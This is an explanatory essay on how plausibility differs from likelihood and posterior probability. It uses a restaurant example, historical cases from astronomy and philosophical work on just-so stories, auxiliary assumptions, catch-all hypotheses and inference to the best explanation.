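# Plausibility and likelihood: why people build just-so stories, and what it takes to rank theories by the evidence

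## What plausibility, prior probability and likelihood mean

People explain an event by telling how it came about, and they tend to accept the explanation if it is coherent and fits what they already believe. Philosophers and statisticians who study evidence instead compare a theory with its rivals by how probable each was before the evidence came in and how probable the evidence would be if that theory were true. These two ways of judging a theory often favour the same one, but a small example with numbers shows how they can disagree.

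A restaurant's takings have fallen at lunch but not at dinner. Theory A is that a new competitor round the corner has drawn customers away. Theory B is that roadworks in the street are keeping them out. Either theory can be turned into a plausible story. Under Theory A, office workers like novelty and try the new place at lunch, while the evening regulars stay loyal. Under Theory B, the crew digs from eight until five, so the noise and barriers put people off at lunch but are gone by dinner. The owner will probably accept either story if it is the only one they hear.

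Suppose that in this part of town new competitors cause a fall in takings twice as often as roadworks do. The odds are then 2 to 1 for theory A before anyone looks at the pattern. But a new competitor usually takes customers at both meals and causes a lunch-only loss just one time in ten, while roadworks cause one six times in ten. Out of 300 restaurants with falling takings, 200 would have a new competitor, and 20 of those would show the lunch-only pattern. The other 100 would have roadworks, and 60 of those would show it. The owner's restaurant is one of these 80, among which roadworks outnumber competitors by 3 to 1. Theory A is now less probable than roadworks, although its story is as plausible as before.

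### Bayes' rule in odds form

The count of restaurants is an instance of Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence changes the standing of a theory. Write E for the evidence (takings down at lunch, not at dinner) and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(B|E) / P(A|E) = [P(E|B) / P(E|A)] × [P(B) / P(A)]

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

3 / 1 = (0.6 / 0.1) × (1 / 2)

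P(A) and P(B) are the *prior probabilities*, or how probable each theory is before one counts the evidence in question. Priors can draw on earlier experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a doctor who starts from how common each disorder is among patients of the relevant kind. It also allows priors to reflect considerations such as simplicity and whether a theory includes a reasonable causal mechanism.

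P(E|A) and P(E|B) are the *likelihoods*. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, here 0.1 for the competitor and 0.6 for the roadworks. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one theory over the other. Here it favours B by a factor of 6. P(A|E) and P(B|E) are the *posterior probabilities*, which are how probable each theory is given the evidence. Odds of 3 to 1 make B 75 per cent probable, provided that A and B are the only candidates.

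The rule follows from the more familiar form of Bayes' theorem, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), where H is any theory. Dividing the equation for B by the equation for A cancels P(E). This helps because P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over every possible theory, which usually nobody can work out.

In the odds form, evidence changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio. If a lunch-only loss had been as rare under roadworks as under a competitor, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would have stayed at 2 to 1 for A, however neatly the roadworks story explained the pattern. The absolute size of the likelihoods does not matter. If E recorded the takings to the last penny, both likelihoods would be tiny, but their ratio might still be 6. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. Suppose lunch trade recovers on a day when the crew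 is off, and such a recovery is four times as probable under B as under A. The odds of 3 to 1 for B then become 12 to 1, provided the two observations are independent under each theory, so that the same evidence is not counted twice.

### Three questions inside "it makes sense"

When the owner hears the competitor story and says that it makes sense, the remark could answer any of three questions.

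| Question | What answers it | Competitor (A) | Roadworks (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the theory have produced the evidence? | A likelihood above zero | Yes | Yes |
| How probable did it make the evidence? | The likelihood, P(E\|H) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| How probable is the theory now? | The posterior probability, P(H\|E) | 25% | 75% |

A good story is useful because it shows that a theory could have produced the evidence. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes it from a bare proof that something is possible, because it lets someone imagine how the thing could come about when they previously couldn't. The relief this brings is easy to mistake for a sign that the theory is true. But a theory could have produced the evidence whether its likelihood is 0.9, 0.1 or 0.001, and very often its rival could have too.

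Saying that "the evidence fits the theory" hides the same gap, because it treats a matter of degree as a yes or no. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, gives an example in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. An experiment yields a whole number from 0 to 99. A precise theory gives a 90 per cent chance of exactly 51, and a vague one gives a 90 per cent chance of some number in the fifties. The result is 51, which fits both theories. But the vague theory spread its 90 per cent evenly over ten numbers, which left 9 per cent for 51, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the precise theory. Someone who checks only whether the evidence fits one theory can miss that it fits a rival ten times better.

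### Plausibility

*Plausibility* is how coherent an account is and how well it fits what one already believes, judged without comparing it with rivals. *A Model of Plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) proposes that a scenario is plausible when several separate pieces of existing knowledge corroborate it, when it needs no convoluted explanation, and when it requires few hypothetical assumptions. "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" does well on all three criteria. "The balloon landed on the pin and melted" is less plausible because the reader has to assume that the pin was very hot.

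These are sensible things to look at, and some of them belong in a prior probability too. But the list leaves out competing scenarios, which makes plausibility behave unlike probability. Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016), in *Plausibility Judgments in Conceptual Change and Epistemic Cognition*, describe plausibility as a judgement of potential truth that falls well short of commitment. Someone may find it plausible that injecting waste water from fracking has made earthquakes more frequent in Oklahoma, and equally plausible that the increase is natural. Two explanations that exclude one another can both be highly plausible but not both highly probable, because their probabilities must add up to no more than 1. Lombardi and colleagues add that plausibility only ranks explanations. It does not support statements such as "three times as plausible", whereas odds of 3 to 1 have a definite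 meaning.

The statistician Andrew Gelman uses dice to show that a plausible result can be improbable. In *Plausibility vs. probability, prior distributions, and the garden of forking paths* (2016), someone rolls a die four times and reports 1, 4, 3, 6. The report is unremarkable, but the chance of that exact sequence was 1 in 1,296. The other 1,295 sequences were just as improbable, and most of them would have seemed unremarkable too. A field with many reasonable-sounding hypotheses is in a similar position. Each may be worth considering, but if they are mutually exclusive, most of them are false.

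In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman observes that the most coherent stories are plausible but not necessarily the most probable, and that the unwary easily confuse coherence, plausibility and probability. The blog post *Plausible detail versus logical consistency* (2019) reprints the passage. Some authors also use "plausibility" to mean probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls prior probabilities "prior plausibilities". That usage is harmless in a formal text, where the numbers must obey the rules of probability, but a feeling that a story is coherent doesn't have to obey them.

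### High likelihood, low probability

A theory that makes the evidence almost certain can still be almost certainly false. Pigliucci (2008), in *probability of gremlins*, gives an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. You hear a noise in the attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, you would strongly expect a noise, so the gremlin theory has a high likelihood. It is still absurd, because its prior probability is close to zero. The noise does favor gremlins over a silent, empty attic, so it raises their probability slightly. But a squirrel or a loose shutter would also make a noise, and each had a much higher prior probability.

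An exotic theory can have a much higher likelihood than its rival and still be improbable. In an example from Yudkowsky, someone tosses a coin ten times and writes down the sequence. A fair coin gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024. The theory that the coin was fixed to land in exactly that sequence gives it a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is about a thousand to one for the fix. Suppose you had thought there was a 1 per cent chance of some fix or other. That 1 per cent has to be divided among all 1,024 sequences a trickster might have chosen, so this particular fix started with about a thousandth of it. The likelihood ratio brings its probability back up to 1 per cent, the same as the probability of some fix before the tosses. If ten more tosses repeat the whole sequence, the odds rise to about 10 to 1 for the fix, because this time the theory predicted the sequence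 in advance.

The owner can make the same mistake with a more ordinary idea. Suppose the owner likes theory A but is troubled that competitors usually hurt dinner as well, and so adds the detail that this competitor opens only at lunch. The amended theory makes the lunch-only loss almost certain, so its likelihood is about 1, compared with 0.6 for roadworks. Someone who looked only at fit would think the theory had improved. But suppose only one new competitor in twenty keeps such hours. The prior odds of the amended theory against B are then a twentieth of 2 to 1, or 1 to 10. Multiplying by 1/0.6 gives posterior odds of 1 to 6. In the picture of 300 restaurants, 10 have a lunch-only competitor and all 10 show the pattern, compared with 60 that have roadworks and show it. The added detail raised the likelihood tenfold but cut the prior twentyfold, so the amended theory is half as probable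 as plain theory A.

### Just-so stories

A *just-so story*, named after Kipling's children's book, is an explanation that someone has made to fit known facts and accepts because it fits, without a test that could have counted against it. In terms of Bayes' rule, the theory has a likelihood above zero, and perhaps a high one, because it was built around the evidence, but whoever made it has not asked what its prior probability was or how probable the same evidence is under rival theories. The lunch-only competitor is a just-so story as long as the owner believes in it without walking round the corner to read the opening hours. It may be true, but the owner would be just as confident if it were false.

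The blog essay *Probabilities and Just-So Stories* (2025) gives an everyday example of a just-so story, the claim that people find critical thinking difficult because it uses so much energy. The claim sounds plausible because everyone has felt tired after a hard day's thought. According to the essay, it is wrong, and anyone repeating it could have looked up why: the brain uses a lot of energy all the time, and concentrated thought adds very little.

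The same essay warns admirers of Bayes' rule that a writer can say some fact is "much more probable" on one grand theory than on another, when nobody has surveyed the possibilities or can measure them. If the writer then assigns numbers to the claim and applies the rule, the result is still a just-so story. Some theories give the evidence no definite likelihood, and arithmetic can't supply one. Even where a theory does give one, an owner who picked 0.1 and 0.6 after seeing the takings, with the answer in mind, would learn nothing from the resulting 3 to 1.

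This objection is right about invented numbers, but the rule can still be useful without exact ones. Rough limits can be enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If the owner knows the trade only well enough to say that a lunch-only loss is three to ten times as probable under roadworks, the posterior odds lie between 1.5 to 1 and 5 to 1, and favour roadworks throughout. The limits need some source other than the wish to reach a conclusion, such as other restaurants' accounts or a guess that the owner wrote down beforehand.

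### "Likelihood" in everyday English

In ordinary speech "likelihood" means probability, so "there is a high likelihood that the roadworks are to blame" is a statement about P(B|E). In the theory of evidence the word means only P(E|H). CERN's *What is the likelihood function* explains that the statistician Ronald Fisher chose a separate term to stress that likelihoods are not probabilities of the theories. One sign of this is that they need not add up to 1. The competitor and the roadworks have likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.7. If the lunch-only competitor replaces the plain one, the sum is 1.6.

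Experts also confuse likelihood with probability. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, write of the "posterior likelihood" of an explanation when they mean its posterior probability. Pigliucci ends his post by telling readers not to confuse likelihoods with probabilities, but a few paragraphs earlier he writes that the likelihood that strange lights in the sky are due to an alien spaceship is high if there was a good prior chance of alien visits. That prior chance affects the probability that the lights are a spaceship, but not the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing such lights if aliens are visiting.

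## Why incomplete theories are hard to score against the evidence

In the restaurant example, each theory had a definite likelihood, 0.1 for the competitor and 0.6 for the roadworks. Most theories people argue about come without such figures. "A new competitor has drawn customers away" leaves open what the competitor sells and when it opens, and the chance of a lunch-only loss depends on both. A *partial theory* leaves open how probable some of the evidence is, because it is vague, unfinished or only roughly true. Bayes' rule still applies to partial theories, but someone has to supply the missing likelihoods, which can be difficult or impossible.

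### Average likelihood

Suppose a theory H leaves some detail open. Each possible value d of the detail gives a more specific version of H, with its own likelihood. The likelihood of H itself is the average over these versions, weighted by how probable each one is if H is true:

P(E|H) = Σ P(E|H,d) × P(d|H), summed over every possible d

Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood. The weights P(d|H) have to come from what people knew before they saw the evidence.

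The competitor's 0.1 was already an average of this kind. Suppose that one new competitor in ten sells only sandwiches, and that these shops cause a lunch-only loss six times in ten, because few people want a sandwich for dinner. Of the 200 restaurants with a new competitor, 20 then face a sandwich shop, and 12 of those show the pattern. The other 180 face some other kind of place, and only 8 of them show it. That makes 20 out of 200, or 0.1. (The ten lunch-only competitors counted earlier are among these 20, and some of them sell sandwiches.)

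### The cost of flexibility

A theory that could have accommodated many results gains less support from any one of them, because the probability it gives a result is an average over all its versions, which can't be higher than the probability under the best version. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes, and a flexible theory has one adjustable setting with ten equally probable values, each of which makes a different outcome certain. Whatever happens, a defender can point to a setting that predicts it perfectly, but the theory as a whole gave each outcome a probability of only 0.1. Suppose a sharper rival gave the seventh outcome a probability of 0.8 and divided the remaining 0.2 equally among the other nine. If the seventh outcome occurs, the evidence favors the sharper theory by 8 to 1. If any other outcome occurs, the sharper theory gave it a probability of about 0.022, so the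 evidence favors the flexible theory by 4.5 to 1.

In an exchange on the blog post *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the physicist David MacKay writes the average likelihood as the likelihood of a theory's best-fitting version times an "Occam factor". The name comes from the maxim that one should prefer the simplest adequate explanation. For the flexible theory with ten settings, the best-fitting version has a likelihood of 1 and the Occam factor is 0.1. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) explains that a complex model can end up less probable than a simple one because it spreads its probability over more possible data sets.

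The point in Mercury's orbit nearest the sun moves slowly forward, and nineteenth-century astronomers could account for all but about 43 arc-seconds of this movement per century (an arc-second is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, implied an extra 42.9 arc-seconds per century and had no adjustable part. Its rivals started from Newton's theory and added something adjustable, such as an unseen planet, a ring of matter round the sun or a small change to the law of gravity.

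Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, compared the two approaches using a measurement published in 1921 by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity. Poor gave 41.6 arc-seconds, with a standard deviation of about 2. The likelihoods of a continuous quantity like this are probability densities, but their ratio works in the same way. Poor's figure has a density of 0.16 under Einstein's theory. An adjusted Newtonian theory could match the figure exactly, for a density of 0.20, so its best version fits slightly better than Einstein's theory. But nobody could have said beforehand what the adjustment would be. Jefferys and Berger therefore assigned probabilities to its possible values using a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, since much larger effects would have shown up in the orbits of other planets. The average density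 at 41.6 then falls to 0.0056, and the likelihood ratio is 28.6 to 1 in favour of Einstein's theory.

The choice of 50 looks arbitrary, so Jefferys and Berger tried every other width. A narrow curve leaves 41.6 far out in the tail, and a wide one has low density everywhere. Even at the width most favorable to Newton, Einstein leads by 27.76 to 1. For any curve that is symmetrical and falls away from zero, the lead is still at least 15 to 1. The symmetry matters because, for a Newtonian theory whose adjustment could only push the movement forward, folding the original bell curve onto the positive side would double the density there and halve that curve's lead to about 14 to 1.

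A bigger model can be worth fitting despite this penalty, so the penalty is not a general reason to prefer small models. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who wrote the 2011 blog post, tells MacKay that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model than the one he has. A bigger model needs a suitable prior distribution for its extra parts. If the prior weights are concentrated near the right values, including those parts adds little to the penalty.

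A sharp theory may also start with a lower prior probability, as the fixed coin did. A result of 51 favors the theory that predicted exactly 51 over "somewhere in the fifties" by 10 to 1. But there are a hundred theories that predict an exact number and only ten that predict a range of ten. If the two groups are equally probable, each exact theory starts out a tenth as probable as each range theory, so a single result of 51 only makes the two theories equally probable, as *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* points out.

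### Rescuing a theory with an extra assumption

The restaurant owner who favours theory A can try to rescue it by adding that the competitor sells only sandwiches. This is an *auxiliary assumption*, an extra assumption that a theory needs to make a definite prediction. The competitor story then gives a lunch-only loss a probability of 0.6, the same as roadworks. But the added detail lowers the prior, because just one competitor in ten sells only sandwiches. The prior odds of the detailed story against roadworks are therefore a tenth of 2 to 1, or 1 to 5. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so the odds stay at 5 to 1 for roadworks.

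The rescue did not make theory A as a whole more probable, because the average likelihood of 0.1 already included the sandwich shops. Theory A is still 25 per cent probable, and the sandwich version accounts for 15 of those percentage points and all the other versions for 10. It is easy to make the mistake of taking the likelihood from the detailed story and the prior from the plain one. An owner who does that combines a likelihood ratio of 1 with prior odds of 2 to 1 and concludes that the competitor is probably to blame.

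The owner could justify those odds by walking round the corner to see what the new place sells. Suppose a new place has definitely opened, and the odds are 2 to 1, before anyone considers the lunch-only pattern, that it, rather than the roadworks, caused the fall. Suppose also that one new place in ten sells only sandwiches, whether or not it hurts its neighbours. If the owner finds that this one does, that observation was equally probable under both theories, so the detail no longer reduces the prior of theory A. The lunch-only pattern has a likelihood of 0.6 under both theories, so the odds remain 2 to 1 in favour of the competitor.

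The philosopher Wesley Salmon describes such rescues in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*. When a theory makes an observation very improbable, its supporters look for a "plausible scenario" that would make it probable, and the argument moves to the scenario's prior probability. Copernicus's theory that the earth circles the sun implied that the stars should appear to shift over the year, but the best observers of the sixteenth century saw no shift. Copernicans could answer that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, in which case observers were certain not to see it. But this required an almost unimaginable distance, which was a very improbable assumption at the time. Salmon thinks the best theory before Newton was that of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the other planets circle the sun while the sun circles a motionless earth.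 The stars turned out to be as far away as the Copernicans needed, so a rescue with a low prior probability can still be true.

The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses probability theory to work out when a rescue is rational. He starts from a point associated with the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong in the combination of a theory and its auxiliary assumptions, but logic alone doesn't show which part. Probability theory can divide the blame. Let h be the central theory, a the auxiliary assumption, and d an observation that rules out the two together but is certain otherwise. Then:

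P(h|d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a|h)] / [1 − P(a|h) × P(h)]

Gershman's leading example is Neptune. Astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The prediction also relied on the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. If, for illustration, Newton's theory has a probability of 0.9 and the no-planet assumption has a probability of 0.5, whether or not Newton was right, then "Newton and no planet" and "Newton and a planet" each have a probability of 0.45. The two combinations in which Newton is wrong have 0.05 each. The straying orbit rules out "Newton and no planet", leaving a total of 0.55. Dividing by that total, the probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to about 0.82, while that of the no-planet assumption falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. It was therefore sensible to look for a planet, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846, after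 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams had calculated its effects.

Le Verrier then explained Mercury's extra movement in the same way, by proposing a planet, Vulcan, inside its orbit. Some reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. If years of failed searches had raised the probability that there was no such planet to 99 per cent, the same formula would cut the probability of Newton's theory from 90 per cent to 8 per cent. On this account, a rescue is reasonable when the central theory has strong support and the assumption it gives up was already doubtful. Gershman adds that "ad hoc" is only a label for assumptions with a low prior and a high likelihood, and the good ones differ from the bad ones only in those two numbers.

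The formula makes rescues look easier than they are because it assumes that once someone gives up the no-planet assumption, whatever replaces it makes the observed orbit certain. An unseen planet could have had many masses and orbits, though, and most of them would have disturbed Uranus in some other way. Gershman defends the assumption of certainty as a description of how people think, arguing that they consider few auxiliary assumptions at a time and expect causes to work reliably. He cites an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time and inferred that something hidden was blocking it. He also says it is unresolved whether people reason as the model describes. The model shows that someone can hold on to a theory after a failed prediction without being irrational, but not that any particular person was rational to do so.

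Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, puts the averaging back in, following an analysis by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. For Uranus, the likelihood ratio of "an unseen planet" to "measurement error" is:

(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²]

Here λ increases with the range of pulls the planet might have exerted, relative to the measurement error, and z measures how closely the errors in the predicted orbit follow the pattern a planet would produce. The first factor lowers the planet theory's score for being flexible, and the second raises it for fitting the data. When λ is 99, the first factor is a tenth. If z is 1, a value that random error often produces, the evidence favors measurement error alone by about 6 to 1. If z is 5, it favors the planet by about 24,000 to 1. Costa reports that the real data made a new planet virtually certain before anyone saw it. But the calculation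 compares the planet only with measurement error. A flaw in Newton's law would have needed a separate comparison.

Costa models Vulcan's possible effect on Mercury as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 arc-seconds, which gives the observed 43 a density of 0.002. Counting the failed searches narrows the curve so much that the density falls to about 10^−18, compared with 0.798 for general relativity. These numbers are illustrative, and the smallest depends heavily on how precisely the failed searches limited Vulcan's effect, which Costa puts at 5 arc-seconds. Doubling that to 10 raises the density to about 4 × 10^−7, hundreds of billions of times higher. General relativity would still lead by more than a million to one, so the ranking is much more secure than the size of the lead.

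Auxiliary assumptions about instruments and observers can sometimes be tested directly. Gershman describes a 1920s dispute over whether certain radioactive bombardments made atoms emit charged particles. Such particles would have produced flashes on a screen. Hans Pettersson's assistants reported seeing flashes, but Ernest Rutherford's assistants didn't. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick settled the dispute by testing Pettersson's assistants under conditions in which no particles could have appeared, and they reported just as many flashes.

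### Vague theories

A vague theory is hard to score because nobody knows the weights of its details, unlike the earlier examples, where we knew that one competitor in ten sells only sandwiches. Suppose the owner has no record of how new competitors usually affect trade, and can say only that the chance of a lunch-only loss under theory A, the competitor, is between 0.02 and 0.6. The likelihood under roadworks is still 0.6, so the likelihood ratio for roadworks could be anything from 30 to 1 down to 1 to 1. With prior odds of 2 to 1 for the competitor, the posterior odds could be anywhere from 15 to 1 for roadworks to 2 to 1 for the competitor, so the owner can't tell which theory is more probable.

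Using the middle of the range doesn't settle the ranking, because the result depends on how the middle is calculated. The ordinary average of 0.02 and 0.6 is 0.31, which makes the two theories almost level. The geometric mean, which is the midpoint in terms of ratios, is about 0.11, which puts roadworks ahead by about 2.7 to 1. It is more useful to find the point where the ranking changes, which is a likelihood of 0.3 for the competitor theory. If other restaurants' accounts showed that new competitors cause a lunch-only loss less than three times in ten, the owner could rank roadworks first without knowing the exact figure.

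Vagueness also lets a believer choose the likelihood after seeing the result. An owner attached to theory A can pick 0.6 because takings fell only at lunch. If takings had fallen at both meals, the same owner could have said that new competitors nearly always cause that. The two claims can't both be right, because if lunch-only losses have a probability of 0.6 under theory A, all the other patterns together have only 0.4.

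### The catch-all hypothesis

The 75 per cent figure for roadworks assumed there was no third explanation. But a large office nearby may have told its staff to work from home, or the cause may be something the owner has never considered. The *catch-all hypothesis* is the claim that none of the theories thought of so far is true. Salmon takes the term from the philosopher Abner Shimony, who thought the hypothesis should have a fairly high prior probability because, in the history of science, the right theory has often been one that nobody had yet thought of.

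Calling the catch-all C, the probability of roadworks becomes:

P(B|E) = P(E|B)P(B) / [P(E|A)P(A) + P(E|B)P(B) + P(E|C)P(C)]

The owner can roughly guess P(C), but P(E|C) is the probability of a lunch-only loss given a cause nobody has thought of. It would be an average over all the unknown theories, with unknown weights. Salmon calls this likelihood "totally intractable", since working it out for a scientific question would mean guessing the future history of science. Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.25 and the rest is divided 2 to 1 between the competitor and roadworks, as before. The probability of roadworks is then 75 per cent if the catch-all makes a lunch-only loss impossible, and 33 per cent if it makes one certain.

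Salmon's solution is to compare theories two at a time with the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the whole denominator cancels, including the catch-all. The odds of roadworks against the competitor are 3 to 1 whatever the probability of the catch-all. But the odds only compare the two theories. Their probabilities could be 75 and 25 per cent, or 3 and 1 per cent, in which case the true cause is almost certainly something else.

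The statistician G. A. Barnard made a similar point in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Barnard argued that probabilities have to add up to one over all possible hypotheses, which nobody can ever list in full, while likelihoods don't require a complete list.

Nineteenth-century physics shows that the catch-all can be strong even while people argue about two known theories. By the 1830s, the wave theory of light had a better record than the particle theory, but the Scottish physicist David Brewster still rejected it. He had found that certain gases remove very narrow bands of colour from sunlight while letting through the colours on either side, and he couldn't see how waves could do that. The particle theory couldn't explain the dark bands either. Salmon remarks that, in hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong at that point. The explanation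 involved the structure of atoms, and problems of this kind helped to overturn classical physics around 1900.

Approximating the catch-all by the most probable alternatives on the list can fail, because an ignored theory with a very low prior can still contribute most of the average likelihood if the known alternatives all make the evidence improbable. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, examine the assumption behind this approximation, which is that theories that add little to the prior probability also add little to the likelihood. As a made-up example, suppose the known alternatives to a theory have a combined prior of 0.299 and give the evidence a probability of 0.0001, while an unknown alternative has a prior of 0.001 but makes the evidence certain. Including the unknown alternative raises the average likelihood of the alternatives from 0.0001 to about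 0.0034.

A new theory needs a prior probability, even though it may have been designed to fit evidence already in hand. Bayes' rule describes how to update probabilities but not how to choose this prior, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes. The paper proposes starting with a class of hypotheses large enough to contain every reasonable one, and giving less weight to those that merely include the data in the theory. This solves the problem in principle, but no computer can carry out the full calculation. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) proposes something closer to ordinary practice. It keeps a catch-all hypothesis without a single definite probability and splits each new theory off from it, leaving the ratios among the old theories unchanged. If the owner hears about the office, that explanation takes its probability from "something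 else", and roadworks remain three times as probable as the competitor.

### When every candidate predicted badly

Because the comparison uses only ratios, a theory that predicted badly can still come first if its rivals did worse. In the earlier experiment with whole numbers from 0 to 99, suppose three runs give 52, 51 and 58. A theory that gave each run a 90 per cent chance of being exactly 51 was wrong twice, and its likelihood for the three results together is about one in a million. Suppose its only rival gave each run a 90 per cent chance of being below 10. The rival was wrong all three times, so the ratio favours the first theory by more than 600 to 1. Someone who saw only that ratio would think the first theory had predicted extremely well.

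One way to guard against this is to include a theory that represents complete ignorance of the subject. This works better than rejecting every theory that gives the evidence a very low probability, which would rule out good theories too. For example, it would rule out the theory that a coin is fair, since every long sequence of tosses is improbable. In the number experiment, the ignorance theory gives every number from 0 to 99 the same chance. Its likelihood for the three results is one in a million, the same as that of the "exactly 51" theory. The "somewhere in the fifties" theory has a likelihood more than 700 times as high. This check exposes a theory that does no better than ignorance, but it can't show whether there is a better theory that nobody has proposed.

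### Choosing which theories to compare

The choice of which theories to compare can largely determine which one wins, when the evidence should determine that. Yudkowsky's essay *Privileging the Hypothesis* describes a hypothetical murder in a town of a million people, with no clues. A detective suggests investigating Mortimer Snodgrass, for no reason except that he could have done it. Two colleagues each name someone they dislike, and one of these suspects has black hair and the other blonde. A witness then says the killer had brown hair. Mortimer is the only one of the three suspects with brown hair, so the police conclude that he is guilty. If 400,000 people in the town have brown hair, the witness's statement has raised the probability of Mortimer's guilt only from one in a million to one in 400,000.

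The essay measures evidence in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. If a diamond is in one of a billion boxes, it takes about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes, and only 4 more to make one of the ten more probable than not. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to reach a shortlist. Someone who puts a theory on the shortlist without a reason has skipped that step, but their comparison of the shortlisted theories can still look rigorous. The error is easy to miss because people often fail to think of the alternatives.

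Following the essay's rule strictly would discourage useful guesses, because someone usually has to suggest a theory before anyone looks for evidence specific to it. But the evidence that puts a theory on the list can be ordinary. The restaurant owner considers roadworks because there are barriers outside the window, which distinguishes roadworks from thousands of other possible causes. Even an improbable explanation may be worth checking if it only takes a five-minute walk round the corner. Checking it is harmless as long as the owner doesn't treat having thought of it as a reason to believe it.

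### Theories that are only approximately true

Bayes' rule gives a probability that a theory is true, but many good theories, such as Newton's theory of gravity, are strictly false. Salmon notes that general relativity corrects Newton's account of the earth's orbit by only 3.8 arc-seconds per century, and people still use Newton's theory because it is much easier to calculate with. It would be odd to say only that Newton's theory is almost certainly false.

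Precise measurements can make a nearly correct theory score worse than a uniform guess. Suppose one theory predicts that a quantity is exactly 100, while another spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 200, and the true value is 100.5. If the instrument's errors have a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 100.5 favours the first theory by about 70 to 1. If the instrument is ten times as precise, the same reading favours the second theory by more than 300 to 1. The first theory is no further from the truth, but it made no allowance for its own error of 0.5, which is now five times the instrument's standard deviation.

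The usual remedy is to state how accurate the theory claims to be. If it predicts a value within about 1 of 100, it again leads by about 70 to 1, even with the better instrument. The probability then applies to the approximate claim. Anyone who sets the margin after seeing the reading is adding an auxiliary assumption to save the theory, which carries the penalty already described. A margin also helps only with errors that people can anticipate. According to *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020), researchers expand a model and push it until it fails, then replace it with one that was not on any earlier list. No set of prior probabilities can cover that whole sequence of models in advance.

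The restaurant theories may also be only approximately true. The roadworks could be keeping away most of the missing lunch customers while a new sandwich shop takes a few. Both theories would then be partly right, and the odds of 3 to 1 would no longer apply, because they assumed that only one theory could be true. The owner would do better to estimate how much of the loss each cause accounts for. If four-fifths of the missing trade comes back whenever the crew is away, the roadworks probably account for about that much of the loss.

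## Whether a good explanation is a reason for belief

So far the restaurant owner has compared theories by their priors and likelihoods. Most people would instead believe a theory because it explains the empty tables at lunch better than its rivals do. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*. Its defenders point to successes such as biologists' arguments for natural selection and doctors' diagnoses. They can add that people often know which of two explanations is better even when they don't know what numbers to put into Bayes' rule.

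### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguishes two meanings of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one that is most probable given the evidence, so the term refers to posterior probability, not to likelihood. The loveliest explanation is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive powers" is almost certainly correct but explains hardly anything. A conspiracy theory that traces a dozen unrelated events to one secret plan would explain a great deal if true, but is usually very improbable.

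If "best" means most probable, inference to the best explanation amounts to believing what is probable, and people still need a way to find out what that is. Taking "best" to mean loveliest makes the advice useful, but requires an argument that lovely explanations tend to be true. Lipton thought loveliness is a guide to probability.

If two theories have the same prior probability and make the evidence equally likely, Bayes' rule gives them the same posterior probability, even if one would provide more understanding. Anyone who thinks that one is more probable has to claim either that one of the priors or likelihoods was wrong or that the rule leaves something out.

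### The best of a bad lot

The best explanation anyone has thought of may be false because nobody has thought of the true one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Being the best available explanation is a reason for belief only if the true explanation is probably among those available, and van Fraassen saw little reason to think that people have a special gift for coming up with true theories. This is another form of the catch-all hypothesis problem.

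One reply is that we should believe the best explanation only if it is also reasonably plausible in itself and clearly better than its rivals. Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots* shows that this is not enough. In its example, someone who shares a flat with two others wakes up to a filthy kitchen. They are angry with the first flatmate and don't think of the second. It is plausible that the first flatmate made the mess, and they have thought of no rival explanation, so the rule allows them to believe it. But the evidence points equally to both flatmates. Requiring people to consider a minimum number of explanations doesn't help, since an angry person might come up with seven before thinking of the second flatmate.

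Davey's solution is to allow the inference only when people are justified in believing that the theory is the best of all the easily available explanations, including any they would find by thinking calmly, checking a textbook or asking a knowledgeable friend. This solves the kitchen case, but in some cases even the experts know too little. Suppose people search a large forest for Bigfoot day and night, in winter and summer, and with hidden cameras, and find nothing. The best explanation is that no Bigfoot lives there. But if nobody knows much about the forest, the next expedition might find animals that flee faster than any known species, which would make "Bigfoot is there but avoids us" a much better explanation than it seems now.

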